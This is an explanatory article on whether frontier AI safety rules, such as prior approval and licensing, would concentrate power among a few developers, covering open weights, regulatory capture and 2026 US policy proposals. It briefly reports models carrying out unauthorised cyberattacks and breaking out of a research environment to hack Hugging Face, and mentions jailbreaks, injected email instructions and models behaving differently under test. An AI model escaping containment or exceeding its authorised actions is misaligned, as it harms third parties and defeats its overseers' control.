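# AI safety regulation and market concentration: approved models, open weights and distributed AI

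## Models, weights and the kinds of safety rule

Governments that want to prevent harm from artificial intelligence can require developers to publish information about their systems, let outsiders test them, or get permission before releasing them. Since 2023, legislators, companies and researchers have disagreed about whether such rules could leave a few companies and officials in control of the technology. This could happen if only a few companies can meet the requirements, or if officials choose which systems the public may use. Supporters of regulation reply that legislators can confine the rules to the largest developers, and that letting anyone download the most capable systems is also dangerous.

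The dispute is mostly about generalist models, which are AI models usable for many tasks, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. A system built only to read chest X-rays is not a generalist model. Most of the rules under discussion in the United States in late 2026 are aimed at frontier models, which are generalist models at or near the highest capability reached at a given time.

### What training produces

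A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, compared the process to auto-complete on a phone, on a much larger and more complex scale. The model's weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what the function computes by setting how it combines its inputs at each step.

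Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless. A training program feeds the model a passage, takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next word, and calculates a penalty, normally −ln *p*. If the model gave that word a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; if it gave it 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The program then uses calculus to find which direction of change in each weight would reduce the penalty, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over a very large amount of text. Any grammar or chemistry the model learns is stored in the final values of the weights, and nobody enters it by hand.

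Developers then train the model further to answer questions and refuse some requests. Altman said that people gave feedback on GPT-4's responses for this purpose, and that the model refused more than 99% of requests for content OpenAI disallowed, a figure the company measured itself. The tendency to refuse is stored in the weights too.

The finished model is a file. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Copying the file costs almost nothing, even though producing it may have required a data centre and a great deal of money.

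### Holding the weights and renting the service

A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private and sells access to the model. Customers send text to the company's computers and get an answer back. OpenAI did this with GPT-4, sharing the weights only with Microsoft. Altman told the senators that offering the model only as a service protected OpenAI's intellectual property and let the company monitor and act on misuse. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

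Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers. A hospital that does this, for example, does not have to send patients' records to anyone. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, cites research in which Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 did about as well as leading closed models at suggesting diagnoses for complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital. The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour, at a small fraction of the original cost. A law firm might do this to improve the model's handling of contracts. Criminals did this, or something close to it, when they adapted the open model GPT-J into WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and phishing emails. The holder can also keep using the same model indefinitely, whereas the owner of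 a closed service can raise the price, alter the model's behaviour, bar a customer or retire the model.

Once a developer makes a model's weights public, it cannot enforce safeguards on later users, repair the copies in circulation or prevent harmful uses, as Nobel and colleagues point out. People who favour open release and people who fear it are largely describing this same fact, since the developer's inability to cut users off also leaves it unable to stop misuse.

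The contrast is a little less sharp in practice because the largest open-weight models need expensive specialised processors, which many users rent from a hosting company. The host can monitor and refuse requests much as a closed developer would, but the customer can switch to another host that offers the identical model.

### Open weights and open source

Journalists and officials often call open-weight models "open source", which is misleading. Open-source software has human-readable code that anyone may inspect, change and reuse. A model's weights are billions of numbers that reveal very little about why the model behaves as it does or what text it learned from. Rebuilding the model would require the training data (or at least a full account of it), the training code and the computing power to run it again. A fully open-source model comes with the data and code as well as the weights,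 under a licence that leaves people free to use and modify all of it. Many open-weight releases provide much less than this. Some also restrict use, as Meta's Llama models have done.

Nobel and colleagues would stop classifying AI systems as either "open" or "closed". They divide a system into eight components, including computing power, data, source code, weights and the standing instructions a developer gives the model, and argue that each can be more or less open. They criticize policymakers for considering only the weights. The US government's main report on the subject, from 2024, dealt almost entirely with weights, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan treated "open source" and "open weight" as the same thing.

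A person with the weights of today's model can decide how that model behaves, but still depends on a company to pay for the large training run that produces the next one. That company may not publish the new model. Nobel and colleagues also warn that large technology companies can use openness to entrench themselves.

### Five kinds of rule

"Regulation" covers very different measures, and much of the disagreement about it arises because some people have reporting requirements in mind while others are thinking of permits. The main kinds range roughly from light to heavy.

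**Disclosure rules** require developers to tell the public or an authority certain things, such as test results or accidents, but otherwise let them release what they like. A framework from Senator Maria Cantwell would have developers promptly report incidents such as losing control of an autonomous AI agent, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

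Under an **outside audit** rule, someone other than the developer checks its models or safety procedures. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor of model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The agreement is voluntary, so it is an example of the practice but not of a legal duty. How strongly an audit rule constrains a developer depends on what happens after a bad result. If the result is only published, the audit amounts to disclosure from a more credible source than the developer.

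Under a **power to halt for cause**, the developer needs no permission, but an authority can order it to stop on grounds specified in law. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a very large system to be slowed or shut down after certain serious incidents (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

Under a **prior approval** rule, a developer may not release a model until an authority has cleared it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would impose this on advanced models. It uses the common term "licensing regime", although the approval is for the model, not the company.

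Under **developer licensing**, a company needs official permission to operate, and the authority can withdraw it. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that AI companies obtain a federal charter, as national banks do, and apply to renew it every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress. The proposal is still a framework rather than a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). It would also require prior approval of high-risk systems.

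The largest step on this scale is probably from halting for cause to prior approval, because it reverses what happens when the authority does nothing. If an agency is slow, understaffed or undecided, the model is released under a power to halt but blocked under prior approval, and the agency can block it without giving a reason that a court could examine. Licensing goes further, since a company that loses its licence loses permission for all its models at once.

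How much a rule burdens a company depends on the rule's threshold as well as its place on the scale. Most proposals apply only above a certain amount of training compute, revenue or spending. The FRONTIER Act, another of the bills before Congress, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026). A strict licensing law would not affect a start-up far below such a threshold, but a mild reporting law with no threshold might burden it a good deal.

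Open-weight models fit the scale badly. A power to halt a model works well on a closed service, because its owner can switch it off. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, that power affects little beyond the developer's future conduct and any host within the country. An authority that wants to control an open-weight model therefore has to act before release, which pushes it towards the heavier rules. Nobel and colleagues observe that some licensing and certification proposals would in practice have ruled out open release of some frontier models, because the proposals required continuing control, which no open-weight developer has.

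### Three things called concentration

People who warn that regulation will concentrate AI may have any of three things in mind.

*Market concentration* is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales or use. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A market of ten firms with 10% each has an HHI of 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopoly has an HHI of 100² = 10,000.

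*Concentration of decisions* refers to how few parties decide which questions models answer, what models may be used for, and whose values they reflect.

*State power* is the ability of a government to compel, block or punish the parties who make those decisions.

Suppose ten firms of equal size compete on price and quality, and a legislature then requires one agency to approve every model before release. Market concentration stays the same, with an HHI of 1,000. But if the agency only approves models that decline to discuss some subject, all ten firms' models will decline, and a customer who dislikes this cannot switch to one that will discuss it. If the law instead lets the agency refuse a model only for giving serious help in making biological weapons, there is still a single approver, but the firms can make their own choices on everything else.

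| Arrangement | HHI | Who decides what models may do | State power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal firms, no approver | 1,000 | Each firm for its own model | General law only |
| Ten equal firms, one approver with wide discretion | 1,000 | Ultimately the approver | Extensive |
| Ten equal firms, one approver limited to a weapons test | 1,000 | Each firm, except on weapons | Narrow |
| One firm with 80%, two with 10%, all closed, no approver | 6,600 | Mostly one firm | General law only |
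| The same shares, but the largest firm's weights are open | 6,600 | That firm, and anyone who alters a copy | General law only |

In the last two rows, no official has any special power, but in one of them a single company's policy governs most of what people can do with AI. Publishing the weights changes that, though the HHI stays the same if the index counts every copy as the original firm's model.

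These cases are simplified, and in real markets the three kinds of concentration may well reinforce one another. A costly approval process could reduce the number of firms from ten to three, which a government may find easier to pressure. Evidence is needed to show whether this happens, and evidence about one kind of concentration does not settle questions about another.

### From the 2023 hearing to December 2026

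The dispute took its present shape on 16 May 2023, when a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked at the start whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. He said he hoped it would serve the liberty of Americans and "not … the power of the few" (official record in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024).

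Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, then asked for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. The agency could be American or global, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reports that he also wanted tests before release. In the terms used above, his proposal combined the two heaviest kinds of rule with a threshold. He said oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI, GeekWire reported. Senators of both parties supported the idea of a federal AI agency.

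The proposal can be read as a market leader's offer to accept burdens that smaller rivals would escape, or as its request for a barrier to entry in a market it already occupies. A former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses the use of the airwaves, took the second view in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). He wrote that broadcast licences had begun as protection for the public and ended as protection for their holders. His analogy is weaker than it looks, because frequencies are scarce and licensing one broadcaster excludes another, whereas an AI agency could license every developer that met its standard. He noted that AI models are not scarce in this way, but concluded that freely available models would undermine AI licensing as pirate stations undermine radio licensing. He still supported a new agency and enforceable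 standards, provided they covered all AI providers, not only the largest.

Congress did not create the agency. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how political interest moved away from safety for a time and the federal government opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Interest in safety returned in 2026, after frontier models had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. By early December there was still no general federal licence for AI developers, but there was the voluntary accord between the White House and the leading companies, and there were three substantial bills on frontier AI, one of them still a discussion draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models, but only the MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Legislators had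 not agreed which of the core ideas should become law, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They take control in January 2027. President Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself, stays in office. Overriding his veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a bill he opposed would need many Republican votes.

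## The case that safety regulation would entrench a few approved models

Some opponents of approval and licensing for AI accept that the technology could do harm. But many argue that a law meant to prevent harm would end up protecting a few large companies by making their models the only ones the public could lawfully use. Most of these critics want less regulation, but some do not. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

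### Stigler's theory of regulation

The argument owes most to the economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he proposed that an industry normally acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Many scholars at the time still explained regulation as a remedy for market failures. When firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, it is usually called regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

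Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek government control over who may enter it, because cash subsidies would attract new firms and leave less for each company. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let any new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed road hauliers had fallen for decades while the freight they carried grew enormously, even though more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived each year.

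Stigler argued that voters tolerate this because each loses too little to bother finding out. A restriction that costs every household a few dollars may be worth millions to each protected firm, and the firms will spend accordingly on lobbying and campaigns. He also conjectured that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into seeking such restrictions.

Frontier AI resembles Stigler's description in some ways, with a handful of leading companies and a very large number of users who pay little attention to legislation. But some of the likely losers from regulation are also powerful. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column that accuses Anthropic of seeking capture, names Meta, which can afford lobbyists, as the competitor with most to lose because of its open models. Stigler's theory allows for powerful opponents. He found that states licensed occupations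 less often when their members worked for businesses, and noted that employers have a reason to resist licensing.

His evidence was thin. He showed that in the early 1930s American states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where roads were better, and where railways carried goods over longer distances and so competed less with trucks. His results on occupational licensing were weaker. More than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and he claimed only "a modicum" of support from comparing occupations. An anniversary essay in ProMarket says that he overclaimed and that he treated each industry as a single bloc. It also says that his theory struggles to explain why the United States abolished much of its entry and price regulation in the 1970s and early 1980s, including in airlines and trucking. But it credits him with making scholars routinely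 look for business influence.

Stigler noted that politics can favour small firms. The first oil import quotas let the smallest refiners import oil equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest 3.8%. So his theory is a good reason to suspect that a licensing law would help incumbents, but not proof that any particular AI law would.

### Five steps from a safety rule to a closed market

Applied to AI, the argument has five steps, and they need different kinds of rule.

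The first step in the argument is that the cost and delay of compliance weigh more heavily on small firms. Preparing for an audit costs much the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If compliance cost $5 million a year, to take an invented figure, it would absorb 0.01% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion, but a quarter of the revenue of one earning $20 million. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that companies submit frontier models to a new standards body at least 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. A company with older models on sale can keep earning during that month, but a start-up with one product earns nothing until the wait ends. Disclosure rules support this step only weakly, because they require paperwork but no wait before release. Audits cost more,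 and prior approval or licensing adds the delay. A threshold can exempt small firms from all of these requirements, but a growing company still faces the cost when it crosses the threshold.

Critics also argue that regulators will depend on the leading companies for expertise. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, crediting the policy analyst Adam Thierer, says that legislators who know little about AI turn to the firms they mean to regulate. The legal scholar Richard Posner warned in 1969 that officials who deal constantly with one industry face strong pressure from it (reprinted in Technology Liberation Front, 2010). There are signs of this in AI. *How Anthropic Courted Trump* (Alberto, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the Trump administration briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in advance on a plan for formal review of new models, which the White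 House later made voluntary. Alberto infers that officials probably left out the rest of the industry, though the briefings alone do not prove it.

The problem is also hard to avoid. Kahn reported that the administration replaced its first choice to run the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that his successor resigned after about three months. A government that rules out people with ties to the leading companies may have few qualified candidates left. This step in the argument applies only to rules that require somebody to judge whether a model is safe, which include audits, powers to halt, prior approval and licensing. A law that only requires companies to publish listed facts calls for much less judgement once somebody has written the list.

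Open-weight models become relevant at the third step. An official who will be blamed for a disaster has good reason to prefer a developer who can still monitor and withdraw a model after release, which is impossible once the weights are open. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has argued that regulators might impose the same safety standards on open and closed models, and that open models could end up "shut off" because they cannot meet them (Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026)). This would require prior approval, licensing, or a power to halt models that obliges every developer to keep an off switch. It would also depend on how the agency tested models. If it cleared those that people could do little harm with even after altering them, open models with modest capabilities would pass and the most capable ones would be excluded.

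The fourth step is that approval can carry conditions on what models say. Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 included steps to keep the language models the government uses free of ideological bias on subjects such as climate change and diversity. A company can refuse that condition by giving up the sale to the government. Under prior approval or licensing, refusing a similar condition could mean giving up the whole American market. An open demand of that kind would probably face a First Amendment challenge, but an agency with wide discretion might not need to state its demand, because companies could guess what would speed up their applications.

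American officials do not clearly have this power at present. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to require vetting before release, which suggests that the fourth step depends largely on what Congress enacts. Officials do have other means of pressure, however: in June 2026 the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, as Kahn (2026) noted in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

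Finally, critics expect approved companies to gain influence over later rules. This argument is strongest for licensing, which creates a small group of licence holders who all profit if licences stay hard to get. It is weaker for prior approval and very weak for disclosure. The concern also applies to the body Hassabis proposed, because the leading AI companies would fund it. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers and gets its funding from brokerage firms. A former head of enforcement at FINRA has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find paying them cheaper than complying. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities disputes, found that FINRA labelled no broker "restricted" in the first year it could do so, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it.

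This record is worrying, but it shows a regulator being too lenient rather than keeping competitors out. A lax AI regulator could leave dangerous models on the market without making it harder for start-ups to compete. People who fear leniency will probably want a more independent regulator with secure public funding, while those worried about competitors being shut out may want no regulator at all.

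### Howard on full and restricted access

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, developed the most ambitious version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), soon after that year's Senate hearing. He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that suggested safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models.

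Howard starts from the fact that a generalist model, like a computer or a pen, has no fixed purpose, so nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm with it. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service. People inside the developer can still fine-tune the full model, examine its weights and use it to build a successor, so they improve their models faster than outsiders can. Outsiders then have a strong incentive to steal the weights, or to spend the roughly $100 million that GPT-4 may have cost on a model of their own. Howard expects the rich and the unscrupulous to end up with the strongest AI, while everyone else uses a limited version. He adds that a licensing board deciding who may build such models would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

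Howard's argument depends on how powerful AI becomes. If AI stops improving, he thinks licensing would cause some regulatory capture in a fairly valuable industry, which people could live with. He sees a serious danger only if AI becomes as powerful as many advocates of licensing expect. He therefore grants their premise and argues that it makes concentration more dangerous, which is a stronger reply than saying that they exaggerate.

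However, the gap Howard describes already exists, because closed developers keep the full model to themselves for commercial reasons. Licensing could remove the open models that narrow it, so the strength of his objection depends on how close those models come to the best closed ones.

Howard would instead regulate how AI is used. He supports rules for high-risk applications, disclosure about data and models, and safety checks before anyone connects AI to certain sensitive infrastructure. He rejects rules on development because, he says, a model cannot cause harm until somebody uses it. That claim looks weaker than it did in 2023. In July 2026, as Kahn reported, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Howard could reply that running a model in a test is a kind of use, but a law that covered only customers' applications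 would not have applied to the incident.

### Whether licensing could work at all

Howard drew on an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who were more concerned with enforcement. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that malicious developers would not apply for licences, so a government would have to monitor data centres for unlicensed training. The monitoring would have to become more intrusive as training got cheaper. The cost of training an image-recognition model to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months.

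They also estimated the cost of training Falcon, then one of the best open language models. Training had taken 384 processors 60 days, or about 553,000 processor-hours. At the rental prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, that comes to between $0.8 million and $2.3 million before any bulk discount. Their own estimate, under $1 million, is at the low end, but a great many organisations could afford either figure. They concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most.

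Meanwhile, they argued, it would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. Thousands of applications might then share one model's security flaw. If every employer screened job applicants with the same model, an applicant rejected by one could be rejected by all. A few developers would decide what counted as acceptable speech in conversations with AI, and might shift opinions on a large scale. Companies with licences could also dismiss their critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology.

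A licensing rule that cannot be enforced could still concentrate the market if it binds mainly those who are willing to obey. A start-up with investors and an office would have to get a licence or give up, while a criminal group would ignore the requirement. Licensing could then reduce lawful competition without containing dangerous models.

The inference from falling costs is the weaker part of the case. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures show that a given level of capability becomes cheap, but the newest frontier model can remain very expensive, so a threshold that rose with the frontier would still apply to only a few companies. They recognise that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but say enforcement would still take extraordinary powers unless every capable developer complied voluntarily. A delay of a few years could also be worth having if people used it to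 repair vulnerable software or prepare for new biological threats. If they didn't, the loss of competition would have brought little benefit.

### Sacks and the "DMV for AI"

Sacks made the argument prominent in American politics. He was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). His venture capital firm has invested in start-ups. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

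When Hassabis published his plan in July 2026, Sacks said the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation. By August he had turned against it. Freedom Bunker's admiring article *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as saying that the "self-regulatory" label was a fig leaf for a government agency doing "pre-release testing and approval of models". He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He attributed the plan to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as well as to Hassabis, and predicted delays like those for new drugs and aircraft, which he said take years to approve. He said that China would win as a result and that the system would become "pure regulatory capture".

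Sacks was right that the plan could lead to compulsory testing. Hassabis had said the tests could become mandatory for any model a company wanted to distribute in the United States, once they proved effective. The prediction of years of waiting has less support, since Hassabis proposed 30 days, though an understaffed body could take longer. A mandatory version would also cover Chinese companies seeking American users, but it would not slow their development of models for use elsewhere.

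In September Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down together, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Sacks told them to go ahead without asking for anything in return. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a "duopoly on frontier intelligence" and should stop seeking an antitrust exemption and an approval process. He also said that METR, an AI testing organisation that Amodei had suggested as an outside evaluator, was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

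Sacks's word "duopoly" is awkward for his own case, because in August 2025 he had described five major American companies "vigorously competing on frontier models", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). If both descriptions were accurate, the field narrowed from five to two in about a year while the United States had no federal licensing of AI, so something other than licensing must have caused it. Amodei attributes AI's tendency to concentrate power to the resources that powerful models require, according to Ma's *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (2026). Sacks could fairly answer that a market with two leaders is the worst place to add another barrier.

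### When incumbents ask for regulation

Much of the public argument rests on the inference that, because the leading AI companies are asking for regulation, it must serve them. The premise is largely true. According to a Lawfare discussion, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each proposed some form of AI governance, drawing on precedents that range from aviation safety to nuclear controls.

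An AI company's support for regulation does not necessarily mean that it wants to keep out competitors. Its executives might believe the risks are real, or they might expect some law to pass and want a mild one. The same companies also oppose some rules. OpenAI's chief executive asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, but the following year the company opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and outside audits for the most expensive models. OpenAI said that such rules should be federal. This could still be an attempt at regulatory capture, since a company may want a friendly federal regulator and no state regulator. But if supporting a rule and opposing one both count as signs of capture, we can learn very little from lobbying. It is more useful to ask whether a particular rule would raise a newcomer's costs by more than an incumbent's.

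Judging arguments only by motive would also discredit the other side. Meta releases open models, and Sacks's firm invests in start-ups. Nvidia's chief executive, who defends open models and warns against letting "science fiction" fears shape regulation, sells the chips they run on.

A rule can also benefit both a company and the public. The economist Sam Peltzman's more moderate version of Stigler's theory, described in Conversable Economist (2022), uses the example of drug approval. Requiring proof that a medicine is safe and effective may benefit patients on balance, but it also favours large drug companies, which can more easily afford trials. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. Kahn makes a similar point about restaurants. Large chains probably find it easier to comply with food safety rules, but San Francisco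 still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. Restaurants may be too reassuring a comparison, because they are cheap to open. Frontier models are expensive to build, which probably makes AI more like banking or drugs.

Critics reply that they need not prove bad motives. A barrier to entry keeps competitors out whatever its drafters intended, and the people running an agency in ten years may not share its founders' aims. Stigler thought criticising the federal transport regulator for favouring railways was as pointless as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He said the regulator would change its conduct only if its political support and rewards changed. Howard adds that a bad rule can take decades to undo once somebody profits from it.

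Several critics therefore prefer product liability, which makes companies pay for the damage their products cause without giving officials the power to approve releases. Townhall argues that the cost of liability rises with what a product does, whereas an audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. It also complains that Amodei did not mention liability in his September essay. The European Union is moving in this direction. Constantin reports that from 9 December 2026 it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove negligence.

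Liability is not obviously better for open release, since a court might hold a developer responsible for harm done with a copy it could no longer control. Liability also makes companies pay only after the harm is done, and no AI company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. For harms on that scale, supporters of testing want someone to check the model before its release.

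## The case that testing the most capable models need not entrench anyone

Supporters of testing accept much of what critics say about regulation in general, but argue that legislators can confine the rules to the few companies training the most capable models, and that leaving those companies unregulated would not disperse their power. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper Howard was answering, gave the fullest early version of this view. Its 24 authors included academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and according to a note, not all of them endorsed every claim.

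### Why the white paper would regulate before release

The white paper deals with generalist models that could threaten public safety on a large scale, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. According to the paper, no model available in 2023 had reached that level, but the next generation might. It gives three reasons why such models would be hard to govern.

The first is that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning. A model's average error falls smoothly as its developer adds computing power, but some abilities, such as answering questions in Persian, have sometimes improved suddenly. Other researchers think many of these jumps come from scoring methods that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Anderljung and colleagues reply that answers often need to be exactly right. Models can also become more capable after release, as when users discovered that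 telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers.

Safeguards on a released model are also unreliable. People find prompts that get around a model's refusals, or hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant then follows. A developer often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one, since the same text might be used in a company's advertisement or as propaganda.

Finally, capabilities spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but using one cost very little, so many more people could misuse one than build one. When Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on public websites within a week. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 training LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT, although later research suggested that such imitations fall short of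 the original. Thieves could also steal a model's weights before its developer released it.

These problems explain why the white paper does not rely on regulating uses, the approach Howard preferred. Rules for hospitals or power stations would not cover a criminal running a generalist model at home, and a rule passed after the weights had spread would come too late. This argument is strong if a model really is that dangerous. But the first problem also counts against testing, because an examiner may also miss a capability that the developer did not expect. The white paper acknowledges that methods for finding dangerous capabilities were at an early stage, and that models may behave differently in tests than in use.

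### Standards first, licences only for the highest risks

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks for regulation. Experts from industry, universities and consumer groups would develop safety standards, which could later become law. Disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers would give regulators a clearer view of what developers were doing. Governments would make developers comply, and might start with voluntary certificates before moving to fines or licences.

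They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate. They said it might be an excessive burden for the models of 2023. They distinguished a licence to release a model widely, which resembles the approval of a drug, from a licence to develop one. A development licence might be needed because thieves can steal an unreleased model, and because companies use their models internally long before selling them. Governments could subsidise smaller developers to help them meet the requirements.

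The white paper also concedes to critics that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, that officials could abuse their authority, and that a regulator that depends on industry for expertise could end up serving it. Its suggested remedies include action against abuses of market dominance, government support for wide access to low-risk systems, and a waiting period before former regulators can work for companies they supervised. These are sensible, though the waiting period would make experts harder to hire. The paper therefore supports standards and oversight fairly firmly, but licensing only if the danger turns out to be serious enough.

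### What Amodei has asked for

By 2026 Dario Amodei thought the danger was serious enough to justify binding rules. Until then Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, because he feared that detailed rules written too early would miss the real risks. He said the company had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements of little value could take up nearly all the effort.

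Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, argued that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that frontier AI posed real risks to cybersecurity. He proposed that an independent body test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes the two as sharply different on this point, because the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a release.

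Amodei would limit the government's power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The approver would then resemble the one in the first section's table that is limited to a weapons test and leaves companies free to decide what their models say about politics. He also wrote that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and that both need checks on their power.

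However, the essay does not say whether a company would need the government's approval before releasing a model. Amodei compares his system to the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an American airliner before it can enter service. If AI worked the same way, the proposal would amount to prior approval. If a company could release its model once the tests were finished unless the government objected, the proposal would be closer to an audit combined with a power to halt for cause. Critics have much more reason to fear prior approval. Amodei also does not say which protections would stop favouritism, although this is probably the hardest part of the design.

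In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by US companies, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting one. Amodei denied this in a post on Anthropic's website and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He proposed instead that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, go through the same mandatory tests.

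In August Amodei answered the investor Gavin Baker, who had said on a podcast that Anthropic wanted a world in which only it and the government decided who could use very powerful AI. Kahn reports that Baker attributed to Amodei a remark that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world, which an Anthropic spokeswoman called nonsense. Amodei wrote that people who equate regulation with capture underrate how fair institutions can decentralise power. He said courts may feel elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice. The comparison works only if the AI regulator is about as independent as a court. Most regulators aren't, and their decisions are fair to small companies mainly when those companies can afford to appeal.

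### What happens when a small company grows

Amodei answers the charge of regulatory capture mainly by arguing that Anthropic's proposals would burden companies like Anthropic. He said Anthropic tries to "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" while helping smaller competitors. According to Kahn, Amodei pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to cutting-edge models.

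An exemption spares a small company the cost of compliance, but it's less clear whether it gives that company an advantage. If a frontier developer has to wait a month before a release, a smaller rival gains only if some customers see the rival's model as a substitute. Many buyers who want a cheap model for sorting emails would, but a company that needs the best available coding model probably wouldn't.

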